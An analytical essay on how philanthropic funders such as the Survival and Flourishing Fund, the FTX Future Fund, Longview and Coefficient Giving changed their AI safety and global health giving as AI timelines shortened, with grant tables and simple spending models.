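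An organisation that switches from studying several kinds of catastrophe to studying AI raises AI's share of funding even if its grant stays the same. The *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* post attributes the shift in recent rounds to advances in AI. It also reports that earlier rounds gave more to nuclear risk and general disaster resilience, but it does not analyse those years in the same depth.

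### Tallinn's pledge

The size of the rounds depends mostly on Jaan Tallinn. In *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he publicly committed to giving, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. He was already donating cryptocurrency. Fortune (2020) reported that he had given 350 ether in 2018 and 50 bitcoin in 2020 to Faculty AI, a London company, for work on AI safety.

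The rule is equivalent to setting aside 20,000 ether a year and selling it at that year's lowest price. The minimum rises with the donor's likely wealth, but a brief spike in the price doesn't commit him to giving more. His yearly reports give the following results for three of the five years.

| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum under the pledge | What Tallinn gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718 | $14.4M | $22M |
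| 2023 | $1,190 | $23.8M | $44M |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42M | $51M |

These sums include giving outside the fund, so they don't match its totals. Tallinn's pledged minimum almost tripled between 2021 and 2024 because ether's lowest price did. The formula doesn't refer to AI, so a collapse in the price would have cut the minimum even if transformative AI seemed close. He gave more than the minimum every time, by about 50% in 2021, 85% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, so the pledge explains only part of his giving.

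Money wasn't always the tightest limit. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022), Tallinn expected that if ether held its price, the S-process alone couldn't handle the amount he would have to give, though a large separate charitable project might take some of it. By April 2025 he described the fund's money as "ridiculously contested" (*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, 2025), and the fund introduced matching pledges partly to push applicants to find other donors. After the 2024 and 2025 rounds, the fund also published recommendations for grants beyond what Tallinn's money covered, the later set as *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

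When a reader asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for giving away the rest of his fortune in light of his timelines, he replied that he did not and that his timelines were quite uncertain. Even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, he wrote, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on". Under the simple spending models, a donor with a short timeline should spend faster, but those models assume that there are good things to buy. Tallinn had given $51 million the previous year and had unusually good access to people in the field, so his doubt deserves some weight. It is in some tension with his remark that applicants were fighting over the fund's money. Perhaps he could see uses for another $20 million but not for everything he owned.

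### Forecasts or founding purpose

AI already received a large share of the fund's money before most forecasts moved. On the broad count, its share was about 60% in 2020 and 2021, and 71% in 2025. Tallinn's interest in AI goes back further, and he had spoken at a Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI, by about 2010, according to the introduction to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018). He recalls that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived around San Francisco, with a few more in Oxford. He found his collaborators there, and he cites this as one reason so much of his money still goes to the United States.

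By the strict count, however, AI's share rose from about a third in 2020 and 2021 to two thirds in 2024 and 2025. Both counts are partly right, because money moved from organisations that served a whole community worried about existential risk to organisations that work almost entirely on AI. In 2021 the largest recipients included the Long-Term Future Fund and the Center for Applied Rationality. In the first half of 2023 the largest grant, $3.2 million, went to the Alignment Research Center's team for testing AI models, and in 2025 the largest grant went to the AI Futures Project.

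AI funding grew both because rounds got larger and because AI's share of them rose. On the broad count, AI received $3.2 million in 2020 and $24.3 million in 2025. At its 2020 share, it would still have received $20.3 million in 2025, so larger rounds account for about four fifths of the growth. On the strict count, AI funding grew from $2 million to $22.8 million, and larger rounds account for about half of the growth.

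The timing fits changing forecasts only loosely. On the broad count, AI's share fell to 47% in 2022, the year of Cotra's update, then rose by 21 points in 2023, after ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX. The dip may mean very little, because the rounds were small enough for a few grants to change the share substantially. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Center on Long-Term Risk together received $3.3 million in 2021 and nothing in 2022. A single grant to the Alignment Research Center made up 12% of all the money in 2022.

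The fund also paid for some of the forecasts. From 2020 to 2025 it recommended more than $5 million for AI Impacts, Metaculus, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project. One person thanked Tallinn for helping to launch the AI Futures Project and *AI 2027*. A donor who already took short timelines seriously was supporting the people who would later persuade others of them, so if the forecasts and the grants are correlated, either could have influenced the other.

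On balance, the fund's original purpose explains why AI received most of the money, and Tallinn's wealth and willingness to give explain most of the growth. Shorter forecasts plausibly contributed to the later move towards AI specialists, because they give recommenders, applicants and the funder a reason to concentrate on AI. The founding of new AI organisations would have had a similar effect even if nobody's median forecast had changed. Comparing the recommenders' curves from before and after 2022 would help to separate these two explanations. If recommenders raised their values for AI groups they had already judged, that would indicate a change in beliefs, whereas high values mainly for new applicants would indicate a change in the field.

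### What the comparison with Open Philanthropy can show

AI's share of the fund's grants doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy's 35% in 2025 was too low, because the two organisations have different purposes. The change in 2023 is more informative. On the strict count, the fund's AI grants rose from $7 million in 2022 to at least $17 million in 2023, while Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk spending hardly grew. Some of the fund's increase probably replaced grants FTX would have made, but Open Philanthropy faced the same emergency and had far more capital.

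The two funders differed in how they made decisions as well as in whether they had a health budget. SFF set no firm limit on the size of a round. It expected to give around $10 million in the first round of 2023 (the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*), and it gave $21 million. Every round since late 2022 has exceeded its estimate. Tallinn could decide to fund more after seeing what the recommenders wanted to support, whereas Open Philanthropy was ranking its past grants to set a stricter bar.

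SFF could also recruit evaluators for a few months without persuading them to give up other careers. That supports the view that a shortage of grantmakers was holding Open Philanthropy back, and weakens the view that nothing good was left to fund. The support is only modest, because an extra $10 million is small compared with Open Philanthropy's budget, and finding the best $17 million of AI grants in a year is much easier than finding the best $170 million. Also, nobody has shown that the grants SFF added in 2023 were as good as the ones it was already making.

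The Survival and Flourishing Fund still faced limits on its spending without worldview budgets. In 2022, Tallinn thought his process was too small for the money he had to give, a problem Open Philanthropy would have recognised. But a fund of this kind doesn't have to spend a year arguing about how much to take from health before it can expand AI funding. The 2023 figures are consistent with that having helped, though they can't show how much, because the two funders also differed in staff, donors and market losses.

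The separation between them has since weakened. In the 2026 main round, Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder, and the total reached $63.6 million, compared with an estimate of $14–28 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists about $29 million in grants in Moskovitz's name, including $3 million for Lightcone and about $1.2 million for a foundation that works on longevity.

The same year, the fund started to reserve money for particular causes. It planned three themed rounds of $2–4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", according to a copy of its announcement on Granted AI, a site that lists grants. Each round has recommenders with expertise in its field, and the stated aim is to help applicants who may not have found support in earlier rounds. The fund planned to give these causes about 30% of the year's expected funding, but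 the main round grew so much that they will probably receive less than a sixth. Open competition had favoured AI so heavily that the fund created something close to worldview budgets, though with much smaller sums, so that other causes could still get funding.

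## The FTX Future Fund and smaller funds

The FTX Future Fund had no global health budget either, and it had far more money to offer than Tallinn. It published its probability estimates for the arrival of advanced AI and the amounts it would pay anyone who changed its mind. In its first four months, it gave about 15% of its money to AI. It should have given AI a large share if worldview budgets were what kept Open Philanthropy from spending more on AI.

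### Three ways of giving money away

The FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 with a team of four. Its chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who had run Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants. When a reader asked whether its published areas of interest were in order of importance, the fund replied that they weren't, and that the team disagreed about the order. It also had no fixed shares of funding for its causes.

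The Future Fund's main aim for 2022 was to test methods of giving at scale. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by late June in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. Some came from an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. Others came from "regranting", in which the fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It approved their choices, usually within 72 hours, unless it saw a serious risk. Staff found the rest themselves. The AI figures below for grants and investments found by staff are the AI total minus the other two routes.

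| Route | Grants | Money | AI grants | Money for AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M | 19% |
| Found by staff | 25 | $73M | 1 | about $4M | about 5% |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M | 15% |

The outsiders put about a third of their money into AI, while the staff, who directed more than half of the total, put in about a twentieth of theirs. The gap is partly due to one regrant of $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model. Without it, AI's share of regranting falls to roughly a quarter. The staff also made large grants to organisations that cover several causes, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, so some of that money may have reached AI projects later.

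Even so, 15% is a low share for AI safety at a fund devoted to the long-term future. Work on pandemics and other catastrophes received $30 million, and the effective altruism movement received $34 million. Open Philanthropy had given AI safety very roughly two fifths of its longtermist money, so AI safety received a larger share of longtermist money from a funder with worldview budgets than from one without them.

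A reader of the original 2022 edition of *Historical EA funding data* calculated that the Future Fund had given ten times as much to AI that year as Open Philanthropy had. The post's author corrected this. Open Philanthropy's downloadable list showed only one label per grant, so an AI grant of more than $13 million appeared under "Longtermism" and was left out of the AI total.

The regranting programme is better evidence about the shortage of grantmakers. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and most of its grants went to projects the staff would not otherwise have known about. One grant gave AI Impacts up to $250,000 to rerun its 2016 survey of AI researchers, so the Future Fund, like Tallinn, helped pay for the forecasts. The programme showed that four people could give away money very quickly by letting others choose the grants. Giving it away well is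 harder, and the team had little time to carry out the systematic review of the programme's quality that it had planned for after October.

### A price on changing the forecast

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed or informed its beliefs about AI. The fund defined AGI as programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly as such programs would. In the last row of the table, "catastrophe" means human extinction, or a drastic loss of humanity's potential, caused by people losing control of an AGI.

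| Proposition | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

These were Beckstead's own betting odds, and colleagues and donors did not necessarily share them. He started from an estimate by Davidson of Open Philanthropy that gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036 before considering any details of the technology. He then allowed for continued progress in hardware and algorithms, and for extreme uncertainty about how much computation AGI would need. For the risk of catastrophe, he relied largely on an analysis by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, though he thought its final estimate might be somewhat low. The two largest funders in the field were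 therefore relying on much of the same research, which made their agreement weaker evidence than it appeared.

Beckstead described his forecast as a probability distribution about twice as dense at the start of the century as at the end. With 60% of its probability before 2100, a distribution of that shape has 20% before 2043, as he stated, and reaches 50% in the early 2080s, about four decades after the median Cotra had published the month before. Beckstead mentioned her shorter timelines but kept his own because he was "not impressed enough" by the arguments for AGI within five to ten years to change them much.

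The FTX Future Fund moved faster than any other funder, even though it had one of the longest AI timelines. It spent quickly because of Bankman-Fried's apparent wealth and because it wanted to find out which methods of giving could grow. Outsiders would have been wrong to take its fast spending as a sign of short timelines.

The announcement tied money to these beliefs. The fund strongly suspected that at least one of three things was true: AI was "a misguided sideshow", AI deserved even more attention, or the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem. It wrote that finding out "would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". The fund never published a rule for how much money would move, but the logarithmic rule for dividing a budget can give a rough estimate if we assume that AI starts with 15% of the money and that its weight rises and falls in proportion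 to the probability of AGI by 2043.

| Probability of AGI by 2043 | AI's share of the budget |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 45% | 28% |
| 75% | 40% |

This exaggerates the effect, since AGI after 2043 would matter too, but the prizes still look cheap compared with the possible gain. For a fund giving $1 billion a year, the most the Future Fund thought it could spend in 2022, a move from 20% to 45% would send another $130 million a year to AI. If that money did 5% more good in its new use, the gain would be worth $6.5 million a year, or 13 times the prize.

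The 10% and 45% thresholds also match the range of views among the judges of Open Philanthropy's later contest. The Future Fund considered either figure far enough from 20% to change its thinking significantly, yet Open Philanthropy had judges at both ends deciding on the same question.

The design had weaknesses, some of which the fund admitted. It rewarded people for disagreeing with the published odds. Someone who agreed with them could win at most $200,000, for writing a new standard reference on the subject. The fund was also judging challenges to its own past spending. As a check, it asked Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to choose a panel of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. The panel could recommend $200,000 awards for entries the staff had passed over.

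The prize was never tested. The Future Fund team resigned in an open letter on 10 November, six weeks before the deadline for entries (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead added a personal note to the announcement, saying that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid. In June 2023 Ted Sanders posted an essay arguing that transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely. LessWrong lists it under *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, but it was an entry for Open Philanthropy's later contest. The same argument would have met the condition for $1.5 million if it had persuaded the Future Fund while the prize was open.

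Open Philanthropy hoped that its contest would also encourage people who had begun essays for the Future Fund to publish them. The winning entries didn't change its judges' views much, and neither contest is known to have redirected any money. The Future Fund's announcement is good evidence that a large funder believed its allocation should depend on AI timelines. It is unknown whether the fund would have changed its allocation if its timeline had changed, and it had already left its odds unchanged after one important new forecast, Cotra's.

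The collapse also makes the fund's final total uncertain. The $132 million counted in June is more than the EA Forum's figure of around $100 million for the fund's whole life, perhaps because the larger figure includes investments and promises the fund never paid. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report that some university researchers had not received promised money, while others were trying to return grants before a court could order them to.

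### The Long-Term Future Fund narrows to AI

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and collected donations from the public. Its managers, most of whom had other jobs, could support any cause that might improve the long-term future. Donors did not choose among causes, so the managers could shift all the fund's money to AI without asking anyone, and over several years they shifted nearly all of it. *Closing the LTFF*, by one of the managers, says the fund became "mostly focused on AI risk" in practice.

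The change probably reflects the fund managers' beliefs as well as the applications they received. Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped write the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024. In those 11 months the fund paid $5.4 million to 141 grantees, an average of about $38,000 each. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was almost seven times that average. Even if a fund this size had switched entirely to AI, it would have added less money to the field than one large Open Philanthropy grant.

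The fund has since closed. *Closing the LTFF* explains why, and its explanation qualifies the common claim that the field is short of grantmakers. Its author doubts that spending more hours evaluating proposals would do most to help the field use billions of dollars well, and thinks the ability to notice important considerations that others have underrated is scarcer. People who work full time on AI safety are more likely to have that ability, so the fund relied on them as part-time managers, but part-time managers are badly suited to getting through hundreds of small applications. Several of the grants that most excited the author also took a disproportionate amount of legal work because they went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics.

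EA Funds has replaced its Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers could move freely between long-term causes, with a Transformative AI Fund that has a full-time team. The new fund will support work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI, at least for now.

### Longview's donors and its public fund

Longview Philanthropy has advised major donors since 2018 on AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. Its *Grantmaking* explains that at least two staff members must consider a project exceptional before Longview recommends a grant, and that donors then decide. Donors can also give to private funds for particular subjects, such as the nuclear fund. A new AI forecast won't redirect money given to that fund unless the donor changes their mind.

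Longview's AI work expanded late in the period, but quickly. It opened a private Frontier AI Fund in the last quarter of 2024, and by April 2025 the fund had raised $8.6 million and Longview had two AI grantmakers (Longview Philanthropy's *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors*). By September the fund had raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025 and entered 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons (Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*).

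The best evidence of AI's changing share comes from Longview's much smaller Emerging Challenges Fund, which anyone could give to and whose managers chose among all three subjects. The fund's 2024 report lists about $1.3 million in new grants that year. Six European civil society groups received 57% of this for emergency work on the EU's AI Act. Counting a group that places technical experts in government and another that advises on both AI and biosecurity brings AI's share to 80%. The remaining fifth went to non-nuclear deterrence and to talks between the United States and China. In 2025, all the fund-supported work that Longview describes concerned AI, including AI's potential to help people misuse biology.

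With so few grants, one decision can change the percentages a lot. The largest item in 2024 also had an obvious cause other than timelines. It funded European groups working on a law that was about to be finalized, and a funder who expected AGI in 2080 might have supported them too.

Longview also depended on larger funders. Open Philanthropy gave it about $16 million for general support in October 2024, shortly before Longview's AI team grew. Longview looked for AI projects that the largest donors were unlikely to fund fully, so its recommendations depended partly on what Open Philanthropy left unfunded. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that Longview closed the fund in 2026 because running a public fund across several causes took too much staff time.

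### Founders Pledge and the movement's totals

Members of Founders Pledge, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they earn from their companies and choose where it goes. Moore (2026) reports in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that the organisation moved about $25 million to highly effective charities in 2022, $80 million in 2023, $140 million in 2024 and $180 million in 2025. Moore counts a charity as highly effective if an impact-focused evaluator recommends or funds it. Members gave another $120 million or so to other charities in 2025.

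Moore's estimates for the whole movement help show how little of the money can have gone to AI. They cover catastrophic risks in general. The dollar amounts below are Moore's rounded totals multiplied by Moore's rounded percentages.

| Funders | Catastrophic risks, 2024 | Catastrophic risks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% of $1.2bn, about $240M | 30% of $2bn, about $600M |
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 20% of $650M, about $130M | 50% of $1bn, about $500M |
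| All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell | 30% of $340M, about $100M | 20% of $490M, about $100M |

On Moore's figures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview gave about $60 million of the last group's $100 million in 2025. That leaves about $40 million for everyone else in the group, so Founders Pledge can have put at most about a fifth of its $180 million into catastrophic risks, or about a third if Moore rounded a true share of 25% down to 20%. The amount for AI must be smaller if Founders Pledge members also gave to work on pandemics or nuclear war.

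The last row is evidence against the view that worldview budgets are the main obstacle to AI spending. These funders' total giving rose by more than 40% in 2025, but their giving to catastrophic risks stayed about level. Climate change's share rose from about 15% to 20%, and animals' share from about 4% to 10%. Many of their donors could have moved money to AI as soon as a new forecast came out. They seem either not to have believed the forecasts or to have cared more about other causes.

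The apparent rise in catastrophic risks' share of the whole movement's money, from 20% to 30%, may mostly reflect a change in categories. For 2024, Moore and Hoeijmakers had a separate class for "meta charities", which support other charities or recruit people to work on the movement's causes. It took about 10% of all the money and 20% of Open Philanthropy's. Moore's breakdown for 2025 has no such class. If most of that money was counted under catastrophic risks in 2025, the movement's share was about 30% in both years, and Open Philanthropy's rose from about 40% to 50%. The flat trend among the other funders isn't affected, because their 2024 figures had no meta class.

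The first edition of *Historical EA funding data* used public grant lists to count $2.6 billion in grants from 2012 to about August 2022, roughly 63% of it for global health. A reader of the 2025 edition found that longtermist grants fell 13% between 2022 and 2024 after inflation, and global health grants fell 9%. Missing records probably exaggerate both falls, but the figures give no sign of a general shift towards catastrophic risks soon after ChatGPT's release. Another reader pointed out that several groups studying catastrophes other than AI had shrunk, including ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a disaster. Some of AI's gain at the smaller funds may therefore have come from work on other catastrophic risks, as it did at Longview's public fund, without affecting global health programmes such as malaria nets.

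### Who moved first

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the only funder in this group that clearly raised AI's share of its spending soon after 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund also raised AI's share at some point in the following years. Longview dealt only with catastrophic risks, while Open Philanthropy also had a health budget, but Longview built up its AI team no sooner than Open Philanthropy did. Its AI fund opened at about the time Favaloro took over technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy.

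How funders responded to shorter timelines depended more on who made the decisions than on how freely they could move money between causes. Tallinn and the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had worried about AI for years, and they could act on new evidence as soon as they accepted it. Founders Pledge's members had at least as much freedom but mostly gave to other causes. At the Future Fund, the regrantors favoured AI much more than the staff did, although both were spending the same donors' money under the same remit.

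FTX's collapse held back the smaller funds as well. Longview lost a $15 million supporter of its grantmaking, and many applicants left without funding turned to other funders, just after the Long-Term Future Fund had gone a year without a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Almost all funders were also short of staff time. Longview had two AI grantmakers in early 2025, about as few as Open Philanthropy's technical team had in 2023. The Future Fund had worked around this shortage by giving outsiders budgets to grant, but it lost its money before anyone could learn whether they chose well.

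## How shorter timelines changed the speed of giving, including to global health

Unlike most of the smaller funders, Good Ventures had a large unspent fortune, so it could respond to shorter timelines by giving sooner, without changing which causes got the money. In March 2025, Berger asked whether it should spend significantly faster because timelines seemed to have shortened, but he had grants to reduce AI risks in mind. Moskovitz and Tuna already hoped to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, and Berger thought Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending this required. But the couple were only about 40, so they could still be giving four or five decades later.

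Good Ventures sped up its giving over the next 20 months. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments rose to an expected $1 billion for 2026, but the largest new commitments went to programmes recommended by GiveWell, such as malaria nets and vaccinations.

### Changing the date without changing the cause

Suppose a funder has set aside $2 billion for global health and plans to spend $500 million a year for the next four years. It then comes to believe there is an even chance that AI will make its help unnecessary by the start of the third year. If returns to spending are logarithmic, it should spend each year in proportion to the chance that people will still need the help, so it should move money from the last two years to the first two.

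If the funder instead learns that other donors will give $1 billion to the same programmes in each of the last two years, it should spend everything in the first two years, so that total giving to those programmes is $1 billion every year. The table leaves out investment returns.

| Year | Original plan | AI may end the need by year three | Other donors arrive in year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500M | $667M | $1,000M |
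| 2 | $500M | $667M | $1,000M |
| 3 | $500M | $333M | none |
| 4 | $500M | $333M | none |

This funder gives health $2 billion in every case. If it also has an AI safety budget and brings that forward by the same proportion, each cause's share of the first year's giving stays the same too. First-year grants would rise whether the funder was responding to a forecast or to the prospect of new donors, so an observer couldn't tell the cause from those grants alone.

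### Three commitments in a year

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations, up from the $100 million a year it had settled on in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives several reasons: Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, it wanted to give faster, and other donors were showing more interest in the same fields. The paper does not list AI timelines as a reason.

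Coefficient Giving gave the money to GiveWell mainly because of a correction to the rate for converting between the two organisations' units of cost-effectiveness. Coefficient Giving wants its last health grant to do as much good per dollar as GiveWell's last one. When GiveWell's researchers assessed some of Coefficient Giving's riskier grants in 2025, they rated them only about a third as highly as Coefficient Giving had. Averaging the two views raised one part of the conversion rate from 1.18 to 1.6.

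Coefficient Giving also gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does, and it had found that health made up 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, not 50%. Correcting that share makes the grants look about 6% better. The first correction makes them look 36% better, and the two together make them look 44% better. A change in how benefits are calculated can therefore be enough to cause a large change in health funding.

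In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, calling the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state" (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Four months later Otis Reid, the head of its health and wellbeing work, announced even larger sums for 2027 and 2028 in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026).

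| Announced | Commitment | First reason given for faster giving | AI progress as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $175M for 2026 | Good Ventures' assets had grown | not mentioned |
| July 2026 | $1bn for 2026, including the $175M | more funding expected in future | second of three |
| November 2026 | $1.5bn for 2027, plus $2bn for malaria in 2027 and 2028 | the donors' wish to give faster | not mentioned |

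Grants have grown more slowly than commitments. By the end of November, according to Reid, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants in 2026, worth about $373 million. That is roughly twice the original allocation for the year, but far below $1 billion. In August, Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It supplied $212 million, partly from the $1 billion, and GiveWell supplied the rest.

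In a new arrangement, GiveWell will grant the malaria money itself, starting with a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. The partnership's first $55 million will go to African countries, according to The Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026).

### The reasons given in July

Coefficient Giving's first reason for giving faster was that it expected Good Ventures and other donors to have much more to give to global health in the coming years. It wanted to fill the most cost-effective gaps before that money arrived, as in the invented example. It also wanted charities to start hiring, planning and moving into new regions so that they could use larger sums later.

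AI was "a secondary factor". If people manage transformative AI safely, it could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health giving. A higher chance of such AI, or an earlier arrival, is therefore a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. Coefficient Giving added that Berger and Reid have different timelines, and that the implications for health are more nuanced than for AI work. It has asked for proposals on what transformative AI would mean for its health and wellbeing portfolio.

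Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, made the argument more forcefully that month in a discussion with Berger, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Some heads of AI companies predict that AI will bring abundance within 10 or 20 years. Reich did not make this forecast himself, but he argued that if it is right, fewer causes may need philanthropy by then, so donors who believe it should give much faster than foundations usually do.

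Shorter timelines can explain only part of the July increase. Under the simple spending rule, halving the median forecast can at most double the best rate of spending, but the allocation rose almost sixfold in seven months. Coefficient Giving did not say that anyone's timeline had halved in that time, though it did say that its expectations of future funding had shifted a lot in a few months.

The first two reasons also conflict. Building capacity for the 2030s makes sense if donors will still be funding this work then, but a funder who expects AI to end the need by 2030 should spend less on new institutions and more on bed nets. Coefficient Giving is doing both. In September it invited proposals for new health and wellbeing funds, offering up to three years of support, and hoped that each fund could later absorb at least $100 million from other donors (Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling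 Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026)). An expectation that new donors will arrive explains the plan for new funds better than a short AI timeline does.

In July, the donors' wish to spend faster was the third reason given. Good Ventures had long preferred this, and Coefficient Giving now deferred to that preference more because it expected more money later. In November, Reid put this reason first, writing that the new increase came primarily from Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to give faster, and used the expected funding and the time charities need to grow to explain why that wish made sense. Reid said the reasoning was largely the same as in July, so the lack of any mention of AI doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving had abandoned that argument, though Reid could evidently make the case without it. The couple's preference may also partly reflect their own views about AI.

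### A lower bar for health

To spend more on health in a year, Coefficient Giving has to accept grants that do less good per dollar. In July it lowered its bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, the same level as in 2022–23. Health programmes can now spend about $100 per extra year of healthy life, up from about $50.

If returns were logarithmic, halving the bar would double spending. GiveWell's allocation rose much more than that, partly because Coefficient Giving thinks programmes such as nets and vaccinations are easier to expand than advocacy or scientific research. GiveWell also had its own staff to find the grants, and its research team had grown from 38 people to 79 in two years, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving could therefore speed up its health giving with little extra work for its own staff, whereas speeding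 up its AI giving required grantmakers it was struggling to hire.

GiveWell had lowered its own threshold earlier in 2026, from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, and expected this to allow about $90 million in extra grants that year. By Coefficient Giving's conversion, Coefficient Giving's new bar of 1,000x equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. Grants that just meet GiveWell's threshold would therefore still do about a third more good per dollar than grants that just meet Coefficient Giving's bar. This was Coefficient Giving's main argument for sending so much of the new money to GiveWell.

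### AI as a source of money

Coefficient Giving wrote that much of the expected funding depends on "some extremely volatile assets" but did not name them. Berger was more specific in the Asterisk discussion two weeks earlier, putting the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of donors connected to Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar estimate of $370 billion from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, whose essay that May predicted a "third wave" of American philanthropy.

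Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026, those pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer, like Asterisk, receives money from Coefficient Giving.

Good Ventures could also benefit directly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake, and it will put any large profit back into philanthropy. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple gave more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year but struggled to give as fast as they wanted because their wealth kept growing. That sum was about 3% of the roughly $21 billion they and Good Ventures held, so a 5% return would have more than replaced it.

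Under a rule from October 2026, any shares that result from Coefficient Giving's charitable investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies will go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation. Any profits from those shares will therefore pay for malaria prevention, such as mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026)). Coefficient Giving will keep no financial interest in the companies, though it may choose a different recipient in future.

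The same news can therefore shorten forecasts and enlarge budgets. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking cited rapid revenue growth at AI companies as one reason to expect transformative AI sooner, and that growth also makes the companies' shares more valuable. A fall in share prices without a change in forecasts would help separate the effects of wealth and forecasts on giving. If Coefficient Giving then cut its plans for health, expected wealth had probably been driving them.

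### A bet on future donors

No one knows how much of this money will reach global health. In September Coefficient Giving described the amount as the product of three highly uncertain values: what the assets are worth, how much of them donors will give soon, and how much of that will go to health and wellbeing. For example, if the assets were worth $400 billion and donors gave 10% of them each year, with a tenth of that going to health, health would receive $4 billion a year, almost ten times what GiveWell granted in 2025. But Reich pointed out that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, health would receive $600 million a year.

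*What if the third wave is a puddle*, a forum post, warns that charities may prepare for more money than arrives, and likens the mood to a bubble. The obvious precedent is FTX. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, sees one difference, which is that even if AI companies collapse, nobody could reclaim gifts that their employees had already made from legitimately earned shares. Charities that have only planned for such gifts don't have that protection.

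Uncertainty about future donors can also be a reason to wait. Suppose the last dollar spent on health today does 1,000 units of good. In five years, the same dollar would do 500 units if new donors have arrived and funded the best opportunities, and 2,000 if no new donors have arrived. If both outcomes are equally likely, waiting yields 1,250 units on average, so the funder should wait.

A forecast about AI can reverse that result. If there is also a one in five chance that AI will have ended the need within those five years, the average falls to 1,000 and the two options are equally good. If the chance is the same each year, that corresponds to a median forecast of about 15 years. If the money earns 5% a year while it waits, the median would have to be about seven years for the options to be equal. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the value of helping charities grow, which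 favours spending early. But they show how a timeline could settle a decision even if a funder was considering it mainly because of new donors.

### The dispute over the $1 billion

Some effective altruists thought the $1 billion was a mistake. One critic argued in an online discussion that, over ten years, the money would do more good in AI, biosecurity, American democracy, or new reproductive and farming technologies. Others replied that the money had not come out of the budgets for those causes, citing Moskovitz's statement that budgets were surging in every category in 2026, which the critic found reassuring.

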